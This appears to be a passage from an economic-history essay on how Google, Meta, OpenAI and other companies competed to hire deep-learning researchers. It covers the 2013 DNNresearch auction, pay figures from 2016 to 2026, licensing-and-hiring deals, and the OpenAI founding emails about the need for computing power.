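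## How was DNNresearch sold, and what happened to researchers' pay?

The prices companies paid for AI expertise should show how scarce they thought it was. Google did not disclose what it paid for DNNresearch in 2013. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) put the price at $44 million and described the auction.

### The auction

Days after Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever published their AlexNet paper in 2012, Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, emailed Hinton and introduced him to one of the company's vice presidents, who offered $12 million to hire all three for a few years. That was $4 million each, or about $1.3 million a year if "a few" meant three. Hinton came close to accepting, but other companies were calling him too, so he asked to invite other offers first, and Baidu agreed.

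The three then set up DNNresearch to sell it, because they had realised that large companies would pay much more for a company than for a few university recruits. Radical Ventures' *Hinton & Jeff Dean* quotes Hinton explaining this again in December 2025 to Dean, Google's chief scientist. Comparing acquisition money with salary money, he said "one's 10 times bigger than the other". In his own case, the final price was less than four times Baidu's first offer, though first offers tend to be low.

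A Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could hire a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or hold an auction. Hinton later told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the head of his university department, an expert on auctions, had also recommended one. An auction suits a seller who has several interested buyers but doesn't know what the goods are worth.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent start-up, took part in the auction. Hinton ran it from his room in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main annual conference was taking place. The bids came in by email, and he hid each bidder's identity from the others. Microsoft had complained beforehand that Google could read the bids because Hinton used Gmail, but it took part anyway.

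Each new bid had to beat the last by at least $1 million and restarted a one-hour countdown. If the hour ran out without a new bid, the auction ended. Bidders usually waited until the last minute or two.

| Price | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early rounds | DeepMind, which bid with its own shares instead of cash, dropped out |
| $15 million to $20 million | Microsoft dropped out, then came back |
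| About $22 million | Hinton paused to talk to one bidder; half an hour later Microsoft left for good |
| $24 million | A Baidu executive in Beijing took over the bidding from Yu |
| $35 million to $40 million | Hinton cut the countdown to 30 minutes |
| $44 million | Hinton paused the auction near midnight and went to bed |

Hinton decided overnight to sell to Google. The next day he emailed the bidders to say that bidding would start late, and about an hour later he told them the auction was over. Metz writes that the Google executives thought he was joking, since the price was still rising.

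An equal split would have given each of the three about $14.7 million. According to *Genius Makers*, the book Metz took his article from, the two students insisted that Hinton take 40%. That made his share $17.6 million and theirs $13.2 million each.

### What the $44 million measures

In an auction with rising bids, the price normally stops just above the most that the second-highest bidder will pay. Hinton ended this one before bidding reached that point, so $44 million is only a minimum for what the team was worth to Google. Baidu had also stayed in the bidding until it reached or came very close to $40 million. Microsoft had dropped out at about half the final price, even though it already used neural networks for speech recognition and had worked with Hinton's group. Well-informed buyers therefore disagreed by a factor of at least two about what the three researchers were worth.

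Hinton wasn't a neutral seller either. Metz reports that Hinton later admitted he had wanted to sell to Google all along, and that Yu had guessed this. Hinton could not sit down because of a back injury, so he could not take commercial flights and had no practical way to get to China. He also knew Dean from his summer at Google in 2012. In *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, Jacobs recalls that Hinton was a "64-year-old intern" under Dean.

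Hinton gave Mitchell a slightly different account. He said that $44 million seemed as much money as anybody could want, and that the three of them "then became much more concerned" about whom they would work for. Both accounts could be true if he preferred Google from the start but would have sold to another bidder for enough extra money, though nobody knows how much. Baidu may have had little chance of winning at any price it would have considered, in which case its later bids mainly made Google pay more.

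This matters for the claim that the hiring fixed which companies lead. Besides its bid, Google had its computers and a group that Hinton already knew and liked, so one more bid from Baidu might not have been enough to win the team, even though the auction looks close. Hinton's bad back, by contrast, is a very clear case of Arthur's "historical small events". It counted against Baidu but not against Microsoft, whose headquarters he could have reached by train.

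Baidu lost, but Yu told Metz that the bidding had helped his superiors see how important deep learning would become. Baidu hired Ng less than two years later.

### Why a company costs more than its staff

Google could have offered the three researchers jobs. One reason to buy their company instead is that employees compare salaries. If a company pays one new researcher ten times the usual rate, the others will soon complain, whereas it can treat an acquisition as a single payment outside the pay scale. Buying a company is also faster than recruiting people one at a time, which may take months for each person, and some will refuse. People who already work well together are also worth more as a group than as separate recruits. Krizhevsky had the programming skill, for example, but Sutskever had seen that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and pressed him to try.

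A company that buys a team also keeps it away from rivals. Suppose a team would add $30 million to the profits of whichever of two companies hired it and cost the other $10 million. Each company would be $40 million better off hiring the team than losing it to the other, so each should be willing to bid up to $40 million for work that earns $30 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, argues that buyers still set pay this way, by asking what they would lose if a competitor hired the person.

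Sutskever left Google in 2015, Krizhevsky in 2017 and Hinton in 2023. Together they spent about 17 years there, though Hinton was part-time for some of his. The purchase price was therefore about $2.5 million per person per year at Google, on top of their salaries. This is roughly twice the yearly rate in Baidu's first offer, if that offer was for three years.

### Pay in 2016

On 21 February 2016, Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman about what OpenAI should pay. OpenAI was two months old and making its first full-time offers since its launch. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

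OpenAI paid members of its founding team $275,000 a year plus some stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman ran. It had raised their salaries from $175,000 the day after the launch, when DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, and had asked them to promise to ignore those offers. New recruits got a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000. They could take the bonus as stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's company SpaceX.

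Brockman also showed how uncertain a figure for stock can be. Recruits would have to wait about eight years to sell the Y Combinator stock, so he took 20% off its expected value for each year of waiting, which left about a sixth of it. A bonus of $125,000 in stock therefore stood for roughly $750,000 in 2024 if all went well, a number he admitted "sounds a lot more impressive".

He then listed what competitors were paying. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year in total. Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch $800,000, much of it in stock, and had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Brockman had these numbers second-hand, and candidates have an incentive to overstate them. Even so, the fivefold gap between the offers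 to Schulman and Zaremba, both good researchers, suggests there was no settled market rate.

Musk replied, "Let's go higher", and OpenAI evidently did. As a non-profit, it had to report the pay of its top earners. Its 2016 tax return listed more than $1.9 million for Sutskever, whom Brockman had already marked as a special case, and more than $800,000 for Goodfellow, who joined in March. Both figures included signing bonuses. Goodfellow's pay was about the same as he had been getting from Google.

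### Pay in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the average OpenAI employee was receiving more in stock than Goodfellow's whole 2016 pay package. Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of figures OpenAI had shown to investors, which found that about 4,000 employees were receiving stock worth an average of $1.5 million each. That comes to about $6 billion a year. Al Bayan's *«ثمن الريادة».. 1.5 مليون دولار لكل موظف في «أوبن أيه آي»*, drawing on the same analysis, put the expected cost at 46% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In the year before each company went public, stock pay was 15% of revenue at Google and 6% at Facebook.

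OpenAI's British subsidiary gave its 110 employees £87 million in cash and £168 million in stock in 2025, according to company accounts described in IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. That averages about £0.8 million in cash and £1.5 million in stock per employee, up from a combined £1.1 million the year before. The office also employs salespeople and lobbyists, so its researchers probably earn well above the average.

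The largest reported pay figures are also the least certain. In mid-2025, while Meta was recruiting for a new laboratory, Altman said publicly that it was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta had made such offers and called them cheap for the value a researcher could create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Both accounts could be right if, for example, the offers were worth $100 million in total pay over four years.

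Al Bayan reports pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion. Tulloch, the engineer in Brockman's email, had since left Facebook and co-founded a start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming that its shares did extremely well. Meta called that description ridiculous. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later, on terms that neither side has published.

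| Date | Who | Cash | Stock | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | New OpenAI recruit | $300,000 a year, including target bonus | Could replace the bonus | Brockman's email |
| February 2016 | Ian Goodfellow at Google | $165,000 a year | $600,000 a year | Brockman's email, second-hand |
| 2016 | Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI | $1.9 million in total | Not separated | Tax return |
| 2025 | Average OpenAI employee | Not given | $1.5 million | Figures shown to investors |
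| 2025 | Average OpenAI employee in Britain | £0.8 million | £1.5 million | Company accounts |
| 2025 | Meta's top offers | $100 million to over $1 billion in total | Mostly stock, over several years | Press reports, partly denied |
| November 2026 | A new computer-science graduate | Not given | $40 million over four years | Rumour |

The last row comes from the investor Jason Calacanis, who made the claim on a podcast. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeated it, and its headline named Anthropic as the bidder. Without an offer letter or a named recruit, the figure is evidence of little beyond what people in the industry are prepared to believe.

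Even the reliable rows need careful reading because most of the pay is stock. OpenAI's employees cannot sell their shares on an exchange, so the value depends on the price investors paid in the latest funding round. They can sell only when the company arranges it.

The rise in pay may be partly a result of spending on chips, so it doesn't necessarily show that talent matters more than before. Recruiters told reporters that training a frontier model costs upwards of $100 million and that a very good researcher might save about a tenth of that by improving the method. If so, a researcher's value rises with the size of the computing bill, even if the researcher is no rarer than before, and only companies that can afford the chips have a reason to offer such high pay.

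High pay has not kept people in place either. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count by the data service People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same count, Anthropic's researchers have a median tenure of only 0.8 years, but that doesn't mean they leave quickly, because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the period. If that period was a year, at least three fifths of the researchers must have been there for less than a year, even if nobody had resigned.

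### Licences instead of purchases

Since 2024 large companies have often acquired teams through licensing-and-hiring deals, without buying the start-up itself. The buyer pays a large fee for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, and the founders and many of the researchers resign and join the buyer. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and continues as a separate company with the remaining staff. The buyer gets much the same thing that Google got from DNNresearch, a working team all at once.

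The legal form matters because American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities and wait before making large purchases of voting shares or assets. A non-exclusive licence usually counts as neither. Meta's investment in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had a similar result because Meta bought non-voting shares.

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported price | Who moved |
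|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan and about two thirds of the staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues |
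| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 staff |

Most of these prices come from press reports. Per person who moved, the Inflection deal cost about $9 million, Windsurf about $60 million and Character.AI about $90 million, compared with $14.7 million for DNNresearch. The later deals also paid for a licence and gave investors their money back, so these figures overstate what the buyers paid for the people. The Scale AI figure isn't comparable because Meta also got nearly half of a working business.

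Shazeer had left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, so Google was paying partly to recover an employee it had already had.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, the FTC opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI.

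The British reasoning does not account for a start-up with excellent researchers and few customers, which will look like a weak competitor when a large company hires its team. DNNresearch had no customers, so an authority that judged it by market share would have seen nothing to protect, whatever its three researchers might have built elsewhere.

These deals can also leave the employees who stay worse off than those who leave. 宁明亮Seerning warns that ordinary employees' stock options may be worthless if the founders leave and nobody buys the company. Windsurf's remaining staff faced that prospect for a weekend in July 2025, until another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and gave all of them a share of the proceeds.

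The buyers have not always kept the people they hired. Luan left Amazon in early 2026, less than two years after the Adept deal. At Meta, the expensive recruitment of Wang may have helped to drive out LeCun, whom the company, then called Facebook, had hired in 2013. According to Wilkins, LeCun left to found his own company within months of Wang's appointment, amid tension between the two.

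## How much of the field's expertise did the buyers hold?

The argument that hiring locked in control of frontier AI depends on the incumbents having employed a dominant share of the experts. In December 2013, a month before Google bought DeepMind, Norvig estimated that Google employed between 5% and 50% of the top machine-learning experts, according to MIT Technology Review. That range is too wide to show whether Google's share was dominant. The estimate also covered machine learning as a whole, and deep learning was then only a small part of it.

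Bengio's count is more useful. If DeepMind had a dozen of the world's 50 deep-learning experts, Google got 24% of them in one purchase. If Bengio's 50 also included the three researchers from DNNresearch, Google's two purchases brought it 30%. Google also already had a deep-learning group. Facebook had LeCun and his New York University colleague Rob Fergus, and Baidu was about to hire Ng. On this narrow definition, the incumbents probably employed at least a third of the field by mid-2014. But if there were 200 experts, as Braun's guess allows, the 15 people Google got in its two purchases were only 7.5% of the field.

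Even hiring a third of the experts wouldn't give the buyers a monopoly if those experts were spread across several competing companies. Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were bidding against one another, so a researcher who disliked one of them could work for another.

### What paper counts leave out

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who then ran AI at Tesla, sent Musk figures on who was doing deep-learning research, based on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the leading deep-learning conference. Google had submitted 83 papers, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT between 20 and 30 each. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that within the hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Later that day, Karpathy wrote that Google owned about a third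 of all research.

His own figures don't support a share that high. The four universities together submitted 80 to 120 papers, about as many as Google or more. Google's share would have been only 41% to 51% even if it and those universities had been the only institutions at the conference, and many others took part.

Karpathy had warned that some companies might not make papers a priority. Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, and that he expected it to lead the field in accepted papers per person submitting. Google's computing power may also have raised its paper total. In 2017, Sutskever believed that its Brain group had at least ten times as many GPUs as anyone else.

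Paper counts understate industry's share of AI researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Three years after moving, researchers who left universities for industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

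Paper counts therefore understate how many researchers the companies had. But "industry" in this study means every employer other than a university or college, including hospitals and banks, so 68% is much too high for the technology companies alone. Nearly half of the researchers already worked outside universities more than a decade before 2012–2015, so the hiring in those years added to a migration already under way.

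*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online career profiles to trace about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Three years after finishing a PhD, 5% of the 2005 graduates worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, compared with 11% of the 2020 graduates. About nine in ten of the 2020 graduates therefore worked somewhere else. These figures cover all of computer science, so the six companies' share of deep-learning researchers was probably higher.

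The list of six also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) criticises earlier research for covering only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and the start-ups. Such studies can show whether the incumbents became large employers of researchers, but not whether the most important researchers worked elsewhere.

### What the universities lost

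*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin 2024) provides the best evidence on the effects of the hiring. Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles and the affiliations on published papers to find AI professors who had left their universities. An earlier draft (Gofman and Jin 2021) counted 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, of which 149 were to jobs in industry and 62 were to found AI start-ups. According to Metz (2019), who reported on a still earlier version, 26 professors moved to industry between 2004 and 2009, and 41 in 2018 alone. Professors were thus moving to industry faster three years after the 2012–2015 hiring than before it.

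Gofman and Jin also found that students from universities that had lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was strongest when the professors had left before the students enrolled, and largest for PhD students, according to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*. This is what one would expect if the students missed out on the professors' teaching. Gofman and Jin concluded that events affecting a whole city or university were unlikely to explain the results.

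The professors who left weren't a random sample, and some may have been leaving departments already in decline. But the timing makes a causal effect quite plausible. Such an effect would support the lock-in argument in a way that a count of experts would miss, because a company that hires a professor may reduce the number of its future competitors as well as add to its staff. How much this matters for frontier AI is less clear, since most AI start-ups never try to build a frontier model.

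Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked more broadly at how deep learning changed who publishes AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated AlexNet's 2012 win as an unexpected shock. They used conferences on other subjects, such as software engineering, to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it.

| Type of organisation | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
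|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies did, though some of their gain came from papers written jointly with companies. If the companies had hired away most of the universities' experts, the top departments should have suffered badly, because they had the people the companies most wanted. Instead, the universities that lost ground were mostly ones the companies had less reason to hire from.

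This method gives fairly good evidence that deep learning changed who published, if the other conferences are a fair comparison. It can't isolate the effect of hiring, because after 2012 the companies were both hiring researchers and buying GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the divide to compute, but they infer this from the papers' topics and had no direct measure of each group's computers.

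Academic researchers' share of large models fell much further. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it used more compute than three quarters of the models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams with only industry researchers built about 81% of large models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

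Either a loss of people or a lack of computers could have caused this decline. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared 25 subfields and found that the share of papers by purely academic teams was about 1.7% lower where compute-related words were 10% more common. That is only a correlation, and companies may prefer topics that need large computers.

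Besiroglu and colleagues' observations about China are more informative. Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, and China's government-sponsored laboratories had unusually generous funding and compute. Organisations other than technology companies could evidently build large models if someone paid for the computers, though the same funding could also have paid for staff.

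### Why a share of the experts shrinks

Suppose a company employs 250 of the 500 experts in a new field, keeps all of them and hires no one else, while the field grows by 25% a year. Ten years later there are about 4,657 experts, and the company has 5.4% of them. In general, its share after *t* years is its starting share divided by (1 + *g*)^*t*, where *g* is the field's yearly growth rate. At 25% growth, the share halves about every three years.

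The table shows how much the result depends on what the company does next.

| What the company does for ten years | Its experts | Its share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a tenth of its experts each year and hires no one | 87 | 2% |
| Keeps its 250 experts and hires no one | 250 | 5% |
| Keeps its 250 experts and hires 11% of newcomers | 707 | 15% |
| Keeps its 250 experts and hires half of newcomers | 2,328 | 50% |

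In the third case, the company hires newcomers at the same rate that the six large companies together employed 2020 PhD graduates. By the end, almost two thirds of its experts are later hires. A company that started with no experts but hired at the same rate would have about 10% of the field.

The right growth rate depends on who counts as an expert. Akcigit and colleagues found about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021, or growth of roughly 9% a year. At that rate, the company that hired no one would still have 21% of the field after ten years.

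Deep learning grew much faster. Miserocchi and colleagues studied 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Most would not have met Bengio's standard for an expert, but if one in twenty did, the field would have gained 900 experts in four years, 18 times as many as he had counted worldwide in 2014.

### Do the first experts bring in the later ones?

The example treats experts as interchangeable and ignores any influence they have on newcomers. Someone who believes in lock-in could reply that the first experts attract and train later ones, and know which of them to hire. If newcomers join employers in proportion to the number of experts already there, as in the simple urn, a company with half of the experts can expect to keep half however fast the field grows (last row of the table).

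A company that selected well could also benefit greatly from hiring a small share of newcomers. If one in ten of the 4,157 newcomers in the example, or about 416, will do important work, a company whose experts could recognise them early might hire 208 of them while taking only 11% of newcomers overall. It would then have 15% of the field's experts but half of the newcomers who will do important work.

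Among first-time submitters to ICLR, nearly 14% of those with accepted papers had worked at one of the six large companies in the year before the conference, compared with about 8% of those with rejected papers. The companies had therefore employed a disproportionate share of the successful newcomers, but far less than half. But acceptance is a crude sign of promise, and the companies' computers may have helped their staff write better papers.

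Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether having a paper accepted made researchers more likely to be hired by the companies. Acceptance depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS organisers had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The economists therefore compared researchers whose ICLR papers were accepted with researchers who had similar ratings and career histories but whose papers were rejected. Among people who didn't already work at the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

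The incumbents were therefore still recruiting promising young people well after 2015, as the reply predicts. But they found at least some of them through a public list of accepted papers, which an employer with no early experts could read just as easily. Such an employer would still have to persuade people to come. With enough money it could match an incumbent's pay and computers, but famous colleagues were harder to get.

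Akcigit and colleagues found a similar pull towards large companies. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% around 2017 to 3.8% by 2021, while the share moving to other employers in industry stayed at 2.6%. It looks as if companies' existing strength attracted newcomers, though some of the increase may come from Google changing category. Companies counted as long-established once they were 20 years old, which Google reached in 2018 and Facebook did not reach during the period. However, Google's change of category would also have reduced the share moving to other employers unless something else made up the difference.

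The best reason to think the early experts had a lasting effect is that much of their knowledge was hard to write down. Ahmed and Wahed point out that researchers had a limited understanding of why deep learning worked, so newcomers needed formal training or years of practice. A new recruit at Google could learn from people who had trained neural networks for a decade, and could later teach others. As the field grew, this advantage would shrink more slowly than Google's share of the experts did. But anyone who had learned the work at Google could do it for another employer.

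## Did OpenAI's founding break the incumbents' hold?

OpenAI's founders set out to offer researchers an alternative to the incumbents, and Sutskever left Google to join them. If a few researchers like him could shift the lead in AI by changing employers, hiring early had given the incumbents little lasting control.

Much of the evidence about the founding comes from the emails in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Musk brought in 2024. The founders wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, so they are good evidence of what the founders thought at the time, but the litigants chose which ones to release. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court documents with emails that OpenAI published to defend itself, and both sets have passages blacked out.

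### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that his investment firm, Y Combinator, start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if it worked. Altman thought he could recruit many of "the top ~50", which by Bengio's count was roughly the whole field.

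In June Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people and having a board of five decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world". The board would be Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. By November the planned board was Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Musk objected to that plan's proposal to pay a non-profit's staff partly in Y Combinator stock. He thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. Musk had therefore raised the idea of a for-profit arm before OpenAI launched.

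OpenAI first offered recruits $175,000 a year, and Altman acknowledged in his draft of the launch announcement that other employers paid more. The founders hoped that the non-profit's purpose would make up for the lower pay. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Openness was also meant to help with recruiting. When a critic warned Musk in January 2016 that publishing everything might be dangerous, Sutskever answered that sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

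The $1 billion in pledges was also partly for show. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total of roughly $135 million was more than the original target but less than a seventh of the sum that recruits and rivals had read about.

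DeepMind took the new laboratory seriously anyway. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind would make all of his recruits very large counteroffers the next day, and that its staff had been cornering them at the field's main conference. He told Musk, who asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman wrote that Sutskever had just given his word.

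Google had far more money than OpenAI and tried to keep Sutskever, one of the most sought-after people in the field, but failed. Two months later Brockman worried that Google might offer another recruit "the numbers they threw at Ilya", and in 2017 he argued that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions to OpenAI by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

Researchers also left OpenAI for the incumbents. OpenAI hired Goodfellow from Google in 2016, but he was back at Google by January 2018. That month, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

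### From ideas to clusters

In February 2016 Musk asked his co-founders why the field was taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that he couldn't tell whether computers were also too slow. He wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large clusters of computers, though well worth having, "play a less important role". If he was right, OpenAI had a good plan, because it was spending its money on top people.

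Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. On 12 June 2017 he wrote to Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. His argument depends on the difference between running many experiments and running a large one. A company with a hundred machines had long been able to test a hundred ideas at once. But it couldn't train a network a hundred times larger in the time one machine took to train a small one, because nobody knew how to divide the work efficiently. A university group with a few machines tested fewer ideas than Google, but each of its experiments could be just as big.

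By 2017 engineers had learned to spread a single training run across hundreds of GPUs. Sutskever cited a Facebook paper in which training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256. The richest laboratories could now run experiments that nobody else could. He estimated that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. If he was right, this helps explain why universities' share of large models fell so far even though they still had good researchers.

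He asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two, and Musk told him to find the cheapest way to make sure that compute was not a constraint. In July Sutskever argued at greater length that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If experiments took longer, researchers could not keep the details in their heads, and if they took less time, researchers would use a bigger model. He concluded that the speed of the hardware limited what anyone could discover, just as a particle accelerator that is too small limits physicists, however clever they are.

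He also estimated what OpenAI was up against.

| Laboratory | GPUs | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 | 167 times as many |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 | 25 to 33 times as many |
| OpenAI in July 2017 | 600 | |
| OpenAI's target | 5,000 | 8 times as many |

He gave no total for DeepMind, but he believed it had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Even if OpenAI had reached its target, it would have had a twentieth as many GPUs as Brain.

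OpenAI could afford the 5,000 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for the next year, together about an eighth of what the non-profit eventually raised. But it couldn't afford the plan to increase hardware spending exponentially every year after that. Sutskever thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic's commitments alone now come to about 90 times that.

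Sutskever still thought hiring mattered. In the same email he asked to increase OpenAI's staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, and he called the number of smart people trying out ideas a bottleneck. Between early 2016 and mid-2017, he went from thinking a big computing cluster was a useful extra to thinking a laboratory couldn't compete without one.

These emails call for caution because Sutskever was asking a donor for money and guessing at his rivals' equipment. He was also far too optimistic that month, predicting that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that by the end of August OpenAI would have a complete defence against images altered to fool a neural network. OpenAI published the emails from June and July 2017, and they support its legal argument that the cost of compute forced it to change. But it also published his February 2016 email, in which he ranked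 people above clusters, so he probably did change his mind.

### Looking for Google's kind of money

By mid-July 2017 Musk had told Brockman that a non-profit had been the right structure early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018. The founders also discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up. Sutskever thought exclusive access to its chips, if they worked as promised, would put OpenAI far ahead of Google. In August, according to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Brockman and Sutskever expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million, and she suggested raising between $200 million and $1 billion to start.

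The talks failed in September because the founders could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control, and Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would end up with absolute control over AGI. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations instead. OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being. Brockman and Sutskever believed it could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman was sure only of tens of millions.

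That winter the founders considered selling digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering. OpenAI's safety researchers worried about unintended effects. At the end of January 2018, Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

On the same day, Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk the most pessimistic assessment of OpenAI's position. He thought progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Any company could quickly copy a new algorithm from a published paper, but an algorithm was of little use without the scale to run it. He therefore thought OpenAI might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research.

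Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to operate in 2016, not counting compute. That was nearly twice as much as OpenAI's non-profit ever raised, and Alphabet could pay for it from its yearly profit of about $20 billion. Karpathy expected that OpenAI could attract a lot of investment as a for-profit company, but he thought building a product would take too long and distract from research. He thought the best option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would use OpenAI's expertise to develop self-driving cars and pay for AI research from the sales. He saw no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

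Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that even with Tesla's money, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, but added, "It just isn't zero." Musk and Karpathy both had an interest in the conclusion, since Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked for him. But Karpathy's reasoning about costs was close to what Sutskever had written six months earlier, when he was arguing for OpenAI to grow on its own.

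Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance, "not 1%", of being relevant unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

### How Microsoft came in

OpenAI had been negotiating with Microsoft since 2016, when Sutskever still thought clusters were secondary. In September of that year, Microsoft offered OpenAI three years of computing, worth $60 million at list prices, for $10 million. The discount was worth more than everything Musk gave. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's AI software and promote its cloud service. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and within days Microsoft agreed to drop the promotion and let either side leave at any time.

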